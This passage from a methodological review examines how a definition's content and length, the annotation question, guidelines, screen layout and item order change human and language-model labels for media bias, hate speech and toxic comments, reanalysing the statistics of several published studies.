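In a preregistered experiment, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026, *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*) separated the effect of a definition's content from the effect of its length. They studied bias in news articles, not toxic comments. They recruited 354 people in the United States through Prolific. Each person read six of 300 articles and rated each one for linguistic, gender, political and context bias, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree that the article contains the bias) to 6 (strongly agree).

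For each category, the researchers wrote definitions of three different concepts, all under the same name. Linguistic bias could mean any of the following:

- Loaded word choice, as in "Police crushed a mob" instead of "Police dispersed the crowd".
- Grammar that hides who is responsible, as in "Disability benefits were cut by 8%".
- Demeaning labels for people, such as "junkies".

Each definition had a short version with one example and a long version that described the same concept with more explanation and three examples. Every participant received one randomly assigned definition per category and never saw the alternatives, because people who can compare definitions may exaggerate the differences.

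Average ratings for linguistic bias were 3.77 with the definition about word choice, 3.40 with the one about grammar and 2.97 with the one about labels. How much linguistic bias participants saw in the articles thus depended on a definition that most readers of the finished dataset would never see. For gender bias, the average was 2.33 when the definition concerned how visible men and women were in the article, and about 2.02 when it concerned stereotypes or irrelevant personal details. The definition also made a statistically significant difference for political and context bias, but the largest gaps were only about 0.2 points.

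Those two small effects are less certain than they look. Each person gave six ratings in a category under the same definition, and someone who tends to rate severely would do so in all six. The analysis accounts for differences between articles but not for differences between people. The researchers thought they could hardly separate differences between people from the effects of the definitions, but many people shared each definition, so it should be possible. Suppose stable differences between people made up a fifth of the variation in ratings. The variance of a group's average would then be 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2 times what the analysis assumes. After correcting for this, the effects for linguistic and gender bias would still be clearly significant, but those for political and context bias would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

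Length mattered only for linguistic bias, where the average was 3.50 with long definitions and 3.24 with short ones. Wessel and colleagues conclude that the concept, not its elaboration, drives differences in annotation. That is fair for each category taken separately, but the 0.26-point effect of length on linguistic bias is larger than the effect of concept on either political or context bias, so "almost no effect" is more accurate than "no effect". Agreement was also only slightly higher with long definitions (alpha = .40) than with short ones (.35).

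Overall agreement (alpha) among people who had the same definition and the same article was .39, ranging from .56 for political bias to .11 for gender bias. The definitions therefore changed the average rating of a set of articles without making the ratings of individual articles stable. Two people with the same definition differed by 1.36 points on average, more than the gap between the average ratings under any two definitions.

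Wessel and colleagues also report that definitions mattered most for articles in the middle of the scale, except for context bias. A definition can more easily change the judgment of a borderline article, but part of the pattern is arithmetic. An article whose average rating across all definitions is close to 1 can't have received many high ratings under any of them, while the ratings of an article with an average of 3.5 can vary in both directions. Most combinations of article and definition had only one human rater, so ordinary disagreement between people would also produce wide ranges in the middle of the scale.

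### Models given the same definitions

The researchers had four language models rate all 300 articles under each of the 24 definitions. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are commercial models, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B are small models with downloadable weights. Only the article and the definition changed between prompts. The table gives the largest difference in average rating between any two concepts in a category.

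| Rater | Linguistic | Gender | Political | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

(The 0.84 for people is slightly larger than the 0.80 one gets from the averages for linguistic bias, but the comparison doesn't depend on this.)

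In 15 of the 16 comparisons, changing the definition changed the model's ratings more than people's, by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 4. The exception was Llama's ratings of gender bias, which barely changed because it gave nearly every article the lowest rating whatever the definition. When the researchers reran GPT-4o on 60 articles with some randomness in its answers, the definition still made a significant difference in every category.

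Wessel and colleagues suggest that people have a general idea of "bias" that still influences them whichever definition they read, while models follow the given wording more literally. This may well be right, but the procedure could also have produced some of the difference. Every model query contained a single definition, while people rated four kinds of bias side by side. People could reopen the definitions on each page, but they did so only about 21% of the time for linguistic and context bias and 6.5% of the time for gender and political bias. Some may have forgotten which version of gender bias they were supposed to look for.

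The models' stated confidence hardly varied, so it did not reveal that their ratings depended on the definition. Comparing two models might not have revealed a problem either, because GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings correlated at .73 to .82 with each other, while the correlations between models and people were only .26 to .51. Noise in the human ratings accounts for part of that gap. All four models also gave lower ratings than people did, averaging between 2.09 and 2.45, compared with 3.11 for people.

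Definition length had small and inconsistent effects on the models. It didn't affect Claude's ratings, but Qwen gave higher ratings for gender and context bias when the definitions were long. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) also found no consistent benefit from adding detail to definitions of hate speech, because the specificity of a definition affected how well three models classified messages, but differently for each model.

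### How much of this applies to toxic comments

Changing what a definition of toxicity says seems much more likely to alter the labels than making it longer, for the same reasons as with news articles. A team that replaces "likely to make people leave a discussion" with "attacks a group" has asked annotators to look for something different, even if both definitions appear under the heading "toxic". Adding two more plain insults to a list of example insults mostly repeats what annotators have already been told.

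The effect may be smaller for offensive and toxic comments. Wessel and colleagues chose concepts and examples that differed as much as they could justify, whereas common definitions of offensive and toxic comments overlap a great deal. People also have firmer ideas about what "offensive" means than about what "linguistic bias" means. In the news experiment, people given the same definition agreed most about political bias, and changing the definition made the least difference for that category. Changing the definition of a familiar word such as "offensive" may also make less difference. The Michigan annotators' apparent reliance on everyday meanings suggests this too.

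The tasks differ too. Readers of a news article have many passages to weigh, and a six-point scale can record small changes in their judgment. Most comment annotators answer yes or no about a sentence or two, so the same small change could alter many labels or hardly any, depending on how many comments lie close to their threshold. Average ratings also can't show whether the articles kept the same ranking, so the news experiment doesn't establish whether the definitions shifted readers' thresholds or made them notice different articles.

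The weak effect of length is no reason to think that detailed guidelines for toxic comments are useless. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their long definitions contained no borderline cases and no examples of what does not count. Detailed guidelines usually exist to settle borderline cases, such as whether a slur between friends counts, and settling one changes the definition's content as well as its length.

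This experiment used news, and no published experiment seems to have done the same with toxic comments. The closest recent work is *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025), in which people rated how offensive texts were under ten versions of the instructions, with ten annotators for each text and version. Their scheme covers many kinds of change, including inserted definitions, typing errors, synonyms and requests for an explanation. They single out changes to the set or format of response labels as the most disruptive for both people and models. They did not set out to compare definitions with different content.

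### Old comments under five definitions

Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Harmful Language Datasets*, did vary definitions for harmful comments, though with less control. They took comments from three existing datasets: Davidson's tweets, Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments and TRAC-1's Facebook comments, which were labelled for aggression. They treated Davidson's hate speech and offensive language labels as separate sources, making four in all. They used five batches of 200 comments, each with equal numbers from every source and half of them harmful according to the original labels.

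Workers on the crowdsourcing platform Appen then judged whether comments were harmful according to one of five terms and its definition:

- "Toxic" had Jigsaw's definition, in the version about making "you" leave a discussion.
- "Abusive" meant hurtful language, including hate speech, derogatory language and profanity.
- "Offensive" meant any unacceptable language, or an attack on a target, whether open or veiled.
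- "Hate" had Davidson's definition, with a mention of threats and incitement to violence.
- "HOTA" covered anything hateful, offensive, toxic or abusive.

Korre and colleagues repeated the annotation for each definition five times with different comments. Agreement, measured by alpha, was low and varied between repetitions. It varied least for "toxic" and "HOTA", although alpha stayed below .5 for both. The researchers infer that broader terms produce more robust annotations, but they also ask whether low but stable agreement is preferable to agreement that is sometimes high.

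The inference about breadth is doubtful, because the definition of "abusive" is also very broad, including hate speech and profanity, but was not among the steadiest. Prevalence could also explain the differences, since alpha fluctuates more when few comments receive a label and each disagreement has a larger effect. A narrow definition such as Davidson's could therefore produce unsteady figures even if annotators understood it perfectly. The article doesn't report how many comments workers marked under each definition, so readers can't check this explanation or see whether any definition caused a threshold shift.

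Different workers may have labelled different batches, which would add another source of variation. Of the 200 comments in each batch, 80 were test questions that workers had to answer correctly to remain in the study. Workers could have learned a particular reading of a definition from these questions, or been removed for reading it differently. It is also unclear whether every definition was tested on the same comments. One passage implies that all the batches were labelled under every definition, but another gives the total as 1,000 comments with "200 per definition". If each definition had its own comments, some of the differences in labels would come from the comments rather than the definitions.

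A definition doesn't settle every disagreement between annotators. For example, annotators judging toxicity disagreed about a tweet that began "according to you my place is in kitchen" and went on to joke about taking out the trash. Its author is probably a woman mocking sexism, but neither Jigsaw's definition nor the other four include instructions for labeling irony.

### Training on one definition and testing on another

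Korre and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, a language model often used for text classification, on each source with its original labels. They tested the four classifiers on the newly labelled comments. The table shows their accuracy, averaged over comments from all four sources.

| Training labels | Toxic | Hate | Offensive | Abusive | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, hate speech | 76% | 60% | 62% | 60% | 79% |
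| Davidson, offensive | 74% | 60% | 58% | 60% | 74% |
| TRAC-1, aggression | 57% | 63% | 63% | 63% | 60% |
| Jigsaw, toxicity | 76% | 65% | 67% | 65% | 80% |

The classifier trained on Davidson's hate speech labels did 19 points better when annotators used the catch-all HOTA definition than when they used Davidson's own definition of hate. Even on comments from Davidson's dataset, its accuracy was 82% with the original labels but 64% with the new hate labels, although the word, the main text of the definition and the source of the tweets were the same. The dataset's definition was evidently not enough to reproduce its labels. One difference between the two rounds of annotation is that Davidson's original annotators had to choose between categories, while the Appen workers answered only whether a comment was harmful under the definition.

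Three of the four classifiers did best on the two terms that the researchers regard as most general, "toxic" and "HOTA", while the TRAC-1 classifier did no better on them. The researchers suggest that broad definitions may be easier for both people and models, or that the training data may have matched those definitions better. Prevalence could again explain the difference, because all the classifiers learned from data in which half the comments were harmful. They would tend to mark too many comments as harmful if annotators with a narrow definition marked only a few.

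### The examples beside the definition

Korre and colleagues gave all annotators the same examples, whichever definition they saw. This kept the examples from causing differences between conditions, but it may also have made the labels more similar across conditions, since workers could have relied on the examples and paid little attention to the definition. Wessel and colleagues changed the examples along with the concept, so their participants could have picked up the concept from "junkies" without reading the sentence before it. Neither experiment therefore shows how much of a definition's effect comes from its examples.

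Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, found that examples can strongly influence crowdworkers, but in writing questions rather than labeling comments. They studied 14 datasets for testing how well computers understand language, most of them made up of questions that crowdworkers wrote after reading instructions with sample questions. On average, 72.7% of the samples in a dataset's instructions shared one simple word pattern, as did about 60% of what workers wrote. For a dataset called QUOREF, 36% of the samples asked for someone's name in much the same words, as did 57% of the questions in its training data.

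Questions might share a pattern only because the task naturally leads to it. To test this, Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students in language processing to write questions from two of the original sets of instructions, with and without the samples. For the task about how long events last, 68% of questions followed the "how long" pattern with samples and 38% without. For QUOREF, the pattern about names fell from 32% with samples to 8% without. With only ten participants, the exact percentages mean little, but both differences are large and in the expected direction. The 38% also shows that people write some questions of this kind without seeing samples.

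The repetition affected models trained on the data. When Parmar and colleagues trained a smaller version of T5, a general-purpose language model, only on questions that followed the pattern, it usually did worse on questions that didn't. A specialised model for DROP, a dataset about numerical reasoning, scored 75.7 on patterned questions but 31.8 on the others. The gap disappeared when the model was trained on both kinds. Other models had smaller gaps, but a test set full of the same pattern would still have made some of them look better than they were.

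Wessel and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as showing that guidelines with different levels of detail produce significantly different labels. The people who contributed to these datasets wrote questions instead of labelling existing texts, and the small experiment compared the presence and absence of samples, not levels of detail. Someone who labels toxic comments can't copy an example's wording into them, but could learn to look for comments that resemble the example. If every example of toxicity contains a swear word, annotators may readily mark swearing but overlook a politely phrased remark that would drive gay readers away.

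Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random selection from a varied pool of examples. They also found that more examples don't necessarily help, since in several datasets with many examples, the workers' questions were even more repetitive than the examples. For toxic comments, the pool would need different kinds of harm and different kinds of harmless comment, not just different insults. Researchers could measure the influence of examples directly by crossing two definitions with two sets of examples. Some annotators would read a definition about attacks on groups beside examples of swearing, and others would read the same definition beside polite remarks about immigrants.

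## Asking for an opinion, a rule or a fact

Two teams can use the same definition and still set different tasks, because the wording of the question also determines whose standard annotators are meant to apply. They are meant to answer "Do you find this hateful?" by their own standard, and "Does this meet the criteria for hate speech?" by someone else's, even if they think it is a poor one.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish "descriptive" annotation, in which annotators give their own view, from "prescriptive" annotation, in which they all apply one written standard whatever their own view is. They argue that a team should choose between the two based on what the labels are for, before it writes its instructions.

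### What the two kinds of label are for

Opinion-seeking labels work like survey answers. Researchers can use them to find out which comments divide people, or to train a classifier that predicts how different people would react. Disagreement is part of the result, so a majority vote discards some of what the team set out to collect. The main difficulty is getting enough annotators. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative spread of views on a single comment takes dozens, if not hundreds. One study they cite had 641 annotators but only 15 comments. It is also hard to tell a sincere minority view from a careless label, because there is no correct answer to check against.

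Asking annotators to apply a rule suits a company that has to enforce a content policy. If two annotators disagree, either one has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines don't cover the case, and the team can find out which and fix it. Outsiders can also read the rules and object to them. But someone has to write rules for comments nobody has seen yet, and annotators have to learn them. Where the guidelines have gaps, annotators fall back on their own judgment.

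Many datasets mix rules with opinions. Waseem and Hovy used eleven criteria for hate speech, but one of them, whether a tweet uses a "problematic" hashtag, is a matter of opinion. Davidson's annotators had a definition that depends on what they thought the author intended. Röttger and colleagues reviewed eleven datasets and could not assign these two datasets to either approach. The Michigan instructions also mixed the approaches, since annotators had definitions but answered whether they perceived a comment as fitting them.

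Suppose five annotators split three to two over a tweet in which a gay man jokingly uses a slur about himself. If the team asked for opinions, the split shows how many of the five object to the tweet. If it asked them to apply a rule, the guidelines need to cover slurs that people use about themselves. If the instructions mixed the two, some annotators may have applied the definition while others went by how the tweet made them feel. In that case, a researcher can't report the split as a difference in opinion, a platform can't treat the majority label as a correct application of its policy, and the team can't tell whether anyone made a mistake.

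### Sixty annotators and 200 tweets

Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to three groups, each with ten men and ten women. All three groups labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson's dataset in the same order. The original annotators had split two to one on every tweet, with the majority labelling 100 hateful and the other 100 not hateful.

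- The opinion group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to disregard what other people might think.
- The guidelines group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with a link to detailed criteria. Its instructions asked for objective judgments and told annotators to disregard their personal feelings.
- The control group answered the same question as the guidelines group, but saw only a short definition. A post was hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group, or targeted people for belonging to one.

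Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The last two columns of the table are derived from the article's figures and do not appear in the article itself.

| Group | Raw agreement | Kappa | Chance agreement | Implied share labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 73.90% | .20 | .67 | 20% (or 80%) |
| Guidelines | 93.72% | .78 | .71 | 17% (or 83%) |
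| Short definition | 72.50% | .15 | .68 | 20% (or 80%) |

Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

For the opinion group, this is (0.739 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.67. If annotators gave the answer "hateful" with an overall frequency of p, two answers picked at random would match with a probability of p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.67 gives a p of about 20% or its mirror image, 80%. (The calculation assumes that raw agreement is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer, which is what Fleiss' kappa uses.)

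The arithmetic is consistent with annotators marking either 20% or 80% of the tweets as hateful. Both figures are far from the 50% in the original labels. One group could in principle have marked 20% and another 83%, but that seems unlikely. If the three groups all marked a minority of tweets or all marked a majority, the detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement but hardly changed how many tweets annotators marked. The rise in kappa is therefore a real gain in agreement, not a by-product of prevalence.

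Assuming the lower figures, if one annotator in the opinion group marked a tweet as hateful, the chance that another had marked it too was about 36%, compared with 82% in the group with guidelines. The opinion group marked about as many tweets as the group with guidelines, but its members agreed less often on which ones.

If the share of annotators who marked each tweet as hateful follows a beta distribution, a common model for proportions, a majority would call about 8% of the tweets hateful in the opinion group and 17% in the guidelines group. A dataset labeled by majority vote could thus contain about twice as many hateful tweets under the guidelines, even though individual annotators were no more likely to use the label.

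Röttger and colleagues predicted that annotators within each of the two groups asked about criteria would agree more than those in the opinion group. The short definition did not increase agreement, which is consistent with Ross and colleagues' finding that Twitter's two-sentence rule did not reliably improve it. Asking about criteria evidently isn't enough to get annotators to apply a rule if the criteria don't settle most borderline cases.

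But the groups differed in more than the guidelines. The control group's instructions didn't tell annotators to set their feelings aside, and the opinion group judged whether posts were "hateful", not whether they were "hate speech". One sentence about objectivity is unlikely to explain the whole rise in kappa from .15 to .78, but it may have contributed. The choice of tweets probably widened the gap too, because many comments in an ordinary dataset are plainly harmless or plainly vile, and people agree about those without guidelines.

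A smaller comparison suggests that guidelines can also change how many comments annotators mark. Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, had two students decide without criteria whether 400 of Davidson's tweets were toxic, while two others used a detailed scoring scheme. Kappa was .52 between the students without the scheme and .75 between those with it. By the same calculation as before, both students with the scheme marked roughly a fifth of the tweets (or four fifths), while at least one of the others marked close to half. The scheme probably also changed which tweets counted as toxic, since agreement between a student with it and one without it was only .29 to .40. But with only four people, personal differences could explain much of this. Both students who used the scheme were linguists with five hours of training, while one of the other two studied marketing.

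### Trained annotators and half a million tweets

A kappa of .78 is much harder to reach on ordinary social media posts. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 to find out how Twitter enforced its policy on hateful conduct. They recruited 36 native or near-native speakers, three for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and gave them a rule-applying codebook based on Twitter's policy. Annotators sorted tweets into three categories:

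- Hateful tweets promote violence against a protected group or attack it directly.
- Offensive tweets are abusive or profane but don't target such a group.
- Neutral tweets are all the rest.

Overall kappa was .50. It ranged from .36 for the Spanish sample to .65 for the Turkish one.

Part of the explanation is that most tweets are harmless. In *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier release from the same project with 240,000 tweets, all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets and two of the three agreed on another 6.4%. When only two agree, one of the three possible pairs matches, so raw pairwise agreement was 93.4 + 6.4/3, or about 95.5%. That is slightly higher than in Röttger and colleagues' guidelines group, but with a kappa of .50, chance agreement must have been about 91%.

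*HateModerate* (2023) reports a similar contrast within one project, in which annotators checked whether posts matched written policy rules. They agreed in 89.6% of cases for hateful posts and 91.2% for non-hateful posts, but alpha was .52 for the hateful posts and .81 for the non-hateful ones.

The rarity of harmful tweets is only part of the explanation. Based on the same figures, when one annotator called a tweet hateful or offensive, another gave it the same label only about half the time, though this estimate is rough because the kappa comes from the larger sample. In Röttger and colleagues' guidelines group, the corresponding figure was 82%, even though they had chosen contentious tweets.

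Several differences between the two studies could account for this. Tonneau and colleagues' annotators had to distinguish neutral tweets from offensive ones and offensive tweets from hateful ones, and kappa combines disagreements about both distinctions. Twitter's policy didn't prohibit merely offensive tweets, so some of the disagreement may have been irrelevant to enforcement. The annotators also saw only the text, and a reply about "illegal migrants" can be an attack or a quotation depending on what came before it.

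Each annotator also read far more tweets: 45,000, compared with 200 in the experiment. Only 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across the languages, so an annotator could read several hundred in a row without finding one. The team hid four harmful examples in every batch of 2,500 tweets and returned the batch if an annotator missed any of them. This check catches annotators who have stopped reading, but not those whose idea of "offensive" gradually changes over several weeks.

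Annotators' familiarity with the speakers may also affect agreement. In *HateDay*, kappa was .64 for tweets from the United States but .42 for English tweets from anywhere. An American, a Nigerian and a German labelled the general English sample, because the researchers wanted annotators from different places. The three Spanish annotators were all Mexican, but their tweets came from the whole Spanish-speaking world. This explanation is only a guess, since one unusual annotator in a team of three can lower kappa considerably.

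The training seems to have worked on other material. In *HateDay*, each team practised on sets of 100 posts from existing hate speech datasets until its alpha reached .7. That figure is inflated because such datasets contain far more hate than a random sample of tweets, and because teams stopped as soon as they reached the target. In *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks* (2023), two researchers and a lexicographer similarly refined their guidelines until alpha reached .80. When a professional annotation company then applied the guidelines, average agreement on samples checked against the experts' labels was .71. The .71 is the better estimate of how well such guidelines work for people who didn't write them.

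### Agreement on a rule that may be wrong

The two releases from the Twitter project also show that agreement between annotators is little help in judging the rule they were given. *HateDay* counted political groups as possible targets of hate, and one of its examples of a hateful tweet is "Greens are vermin". As many as two thirds of the hateful German tweets were political. The 2026 codebook lists race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not politics. The average prevalence of hate was 0.7% in the first release and 0.29% in the second. The figures cover slightly different samples, and in 2026 the first author checked every tweet that anyone had called hateful, so the change in the rule is not the only possible cause of the drop. But three careful annotators could agree perfectly that "Greens are vermin" is hateful under the first rule, and just as perfectly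 that it isn't under the 2026 rule, so their agreement wouldn't help decide whether the rule should cover political parties.

Some rules also produce agreement because they are easy to apply mechanically. Hou's scheme gives one point for each kind of aggressive word or phrase and half a point for features that intensify it, such as commands. The two trained students reached a kappa of .84 on the resulting level of aggression, but only .59 on whether a tweet was aimed at other people. One of them remarked that it didn't matter how a phrase was used, as long as some people saw it as aggressive. This approach makes scores consistent but ignores how a phrase is used, which a reader would often want to know.

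In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) raise a different objection to the choice between opinion and rule. They argue that taking offence is personal, while sexism and racism are defined by a society's shared stereotypes, so whether a statement is sexist doesn't depend on whether a particular reader minds it. On this view, asking for personal opinions about hate speech gives equal standing to people who recognise a stereotype and people who don't. One of their examples is the kind-sounding stereotype "Women need to be protected", which most annotators might personally find harmless. It also wouldn't meet the control group's definition in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, because it isn't abusive, so annotators applying that definition could agree perfectly and still miss it.

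They doubt that better guidelines would solve this, since written instructions can't replace a lifetime of being the target of such remarks. Annotators with that experience may be right even when most others disagree with them. They recommend asking separately about offence and about the presence of a stereotype, and recruiting annotators who know the kind of prejudice in question.

The objection is strong against treating a vote of personal opinions as the truth about hate speech, but weaker against asking annotators for their opinions, because a survey can record that many people don't recognise a sexist remark without endorsing their view. The critics' own proposal also needs someone to say what a society's norms are, and they concede that a complete classification on this basis may be impossible. In practice, a team would still have to write down which stereotypes count, and people could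 dispute that rule too.

### Two meanings of "descriptive"

A rule-applying question can have an annotator judge either whether a comment contains obscene language or whether it breaks a rule against obscene language. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that annotators answer the two forms differently, although the answers should logically be the same.

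They call the question about the feature "descriptive" and the question about the rule "normative". Röttger and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, and confusing the two senses would lead to serious misreadings, so "fact question" and "violation question" are plainer terms. The table combines the two distinctions and includes Ross and colleagues' question about banning tweets as an example of asking for a personal view on enforcement.

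| | Does the comment have the feature? | Should it be banned, or does it break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator's own standard** | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Should Twitter ban this tweet? (asked without a definition) |
| **A written standard** | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Does this comment violate the forum's guidelines? |

Röttger and colleagues use "descriptive" for the upper row, while Balagopalan and colleagues use it for the left-hand column and so class both of Röttger and colleagues' approaches as descriptive. Balagopalan and colleagues' own fact questions fall somewhere between the two rows, because annotators got a list of features but had to decide for themselves what counts as, say, obscene.

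### Has the feature, or breaks the rule?

Balagopalan and colleagues invented four simple codes of conduct, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. The forum's guidelines ruled out a comment if it did any of the following:

- It made negative remarks about race, sexual orientation, gender, religion or another sensitive personal characteristic.
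- It threatened a person, group or organisation.
- It used obscene language.

The researchers selected 2,000 items for each code. The comments came from Civil Comments, the collection that Goyal and colleagues also used. Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and Canada gave 20 labels per item in each condition. In the fact condition, workers said whether each of the three features was present and never saw the rule. The researchers counted a yes to any feature as a violation. In the violation condition, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then marked the features that justified their answer.

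In all four settings, annotators found fewer violations when asked about the rule. The average difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, but less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of individual meals and only 3.5% of individual comments.

At the 5% level, the test flagged about 70 of the 2,000 comments (3.5%) as affected by the question's wording, but it could flag up to 100 by chance even if the wording had no effect. Such tests usually flag fewer than 5% by chance when each item has only a few labels, so some of the 70 effects may be real, but the test can't identify which. With 20 labels per condition, it can detect a difference on a contentious comment only if the difference is at least about 30 percentage points. The average over all 2,000 comments is far more precise, so the experiment is good evidence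 that the wording slightly shifts the overall rate of violations, though it provides almost no evidence about which comments are affected.

Some of the gap could come from the way the researchers combined the answers. Suppose annotators wrongly tick each absent feature 3% of the time. With three features, an innocent comment has a 1 − 0.97³ = 8.7% chance of counting as a violation, compared with 3% for a single question with the same error rate. These errors alone could create a gap of almost 6 points. But annotators in the violation condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which the rule for combining answers can't explain. In a smaller check, whether annotators judged the violation before or after the features made no significant difference.

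The two conditions may also have attracted somewhat different people, because the researchers released the tasks in successive batches instead of assigning workers at random. The difference between the conditions remained when they controlled for age and gender, which they knew for only some workers.

### Why the answers come apart

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that annotators give a comment the benefit of the doubt when its author stands accused of something. A mistake about a fact is merely a wrong description, but a mistake about a violation may harm someone. A simple decision rule shows how this could work. Let a be the cost of a false accusation and b the cost of missing a real violation. Someone who wants to keep the expected cost low should report a violation only if its probability is greater than:

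a / (a + b)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false accusation is three times as bad, it rises to 75%. With this threshold shift, an annotator who is 60% sure that a remark is obscene would say yes to the fact question and no to the violation question, without seeing the remark any differently.

If the explanation is right, labels should differ most on close calls. In most of the settings they did, and for meals the share of significant differences rose to 63% among contentious items. The comments fit less well, because differences were significant for 4.9% of those on which the fact annotators largely agreed, compared with 3.5% of all comments. If this isn't chance, something besides doubt must be involved. Perhaps everyone can see that "a damn good article" contains a mild swear word, but some people don't think a rule against obscenity was meant to cover it.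 The researchers lean towards a similar view when they describe judgment about rules as holistic.

The researchers also tested whether missing context caused the gap between the fact and violation answers. Annotators in the violation condition knew what the judgment was for, and a skirt that seems unremarkable at a party may look short in an office. In a third condition, annotators answered the fact questions but were also told the purpose, which for comments was to judge whether a text was respectful. This information should have closed the gap if missing context had caused it, but the fact and violation answers still differed on average in every setting, and the share of comments with a significant difference rose from about 4% to about 10%.

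Thinking about respect may have made annotators notice more rudeness, which would push their answers further from those of the violation group. The test makes this sort of background information an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it can't exclude every effect of context, because being "respectful" is a broader standard than the forum's three prohibitions, and nobody in the third condition was asked to accuse anyone. In another test, asking whether items complied with a code instead of whether they violated it made no significant difference, so ordinary positive or negative wording is also an unlikely cause.

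### Classifiers trained on facts

A platform could train a classifier on answers to fact questions and then use it to enforce a rule. Balagopalan and colleagues cite Perspective as a system whose factual labels can end up being used to enforce rules against toxic content. To measure the consequences, they trained one set of classifiers on labels from the fact condition and another on labels from the violation condition, then tested both on new items with violation labels.

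The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate in all four settings and flagged too many items that broke no rule. Part of this gap follows from the test design, because the other classifiers were trained on the same kind of label used in the test. But the loss in accuracy, averaged within each setting, was as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

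For comments, training ALBERT, a small language model, on violation labels instead of fact labels improved its accuracy by 5.5%. Keeping the fact labels and switching to the larger model BERT improved accuracy by only 2.1%. These results varied considerably between training runs, and the difference in accuracy was not significant in every test, so the exact ratio between the two gains is uncertain.

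The classifiers may also have magnified the difference between the labels. In a preliminary analysis, the share of comments they flagged differed, depending on the training labels, by 13.5 points for comments that mention men and 14.6 points for those that mention women. The annotators' answers had differed by less than 8 points on average. Comments that mention men or women may not be typical of the whole set, but a larger gap would be unsurprising. A classifier turns a score into a yes or no at a fixed cut-off, so a small change in the scores can affect every comment near that cut-off.

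## Screen layout, question order and added information

Labels can change even when every annotator reads the same definitions and only the arrangement of the screens differs. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* by having 1,007 Prolific workers label 20 tweets from Davidson's dataset for hate speech and offensive language.

### One screen or two

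Some workers saw a single question and clicked the category that fitted best: hate speech, offensive language or neither. Others answered yes-or-no questions on separate screens, starting with either hate speech or offensive language. Kern and colleagues give the percentages for hate speech and offensive language. The last column of the table shows the remainder, which is "neither" or, in versions with that option, "don't know".

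| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Two screens, offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

Workers used the hate speech label more often when that question came first, but they used the offensive label slightly less often when its question came first. This is probably because the second question didn't always appear. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), a set of slides on the experiment, reports that workers who started with hate speech saw the offensive language question only if they had answered no. Those who started with offensive language saw the hate speech question only if they had answered yes.

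Under that rule, there can't be more hate speech labels than yes answers to the offensive language question. So the 33.8% must be tweets that workers called offensive but not hateful, and the total share they called offensive, including the hateful ones, must be 39.3 + 33.8 = 73.1%.

The rule also let workers skip the second question, depending on how they answered the first. When hate speech came first, they could skip by answering yes, and hate speech labels rose by 5.3 points compared with the single screen. When offensive language came first, they could skip by answering no, and the share of tweets given neither label rose by 8.2 points. Both increases would be expected if workers were trying to avoid the second question. Survey researchers have long known that respondents give false answers to avoid follow-up questions.

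Another possible cause of the rise in the remainder is that workers who started with offensive language could not record a tweet as hateful but not offensive. About a quarter of the hateful comments in the Michigan data were of that kind. Because the order and the follow-up rule changed together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of order. It is better evidence that splitting the task matters. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, later singled out that finding as the experiment's main result, together with an effect of the annotator's first language.

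The order of the tweets also affected the labels. Workers labelled the same moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing milder tweets, but only 33% after seeing worse ones. This 18-point gap is larger than any difference between the screens, though it comes from a handful of tweets. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, by Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, reports that in other crowdsourced datasets the preceding item can shift a judgment in either direction.

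### Five layouts for 3,000 tweets

Kern and colleagues removed the shortcut by having everyone judge both concepts for every tweet. They randomly assigned 917 Prolific workers in the United States to five layouts:

- **One screen.** The tweet appeared with buttons for hate speech, offensive language and neither. Workers could select both of the first two.
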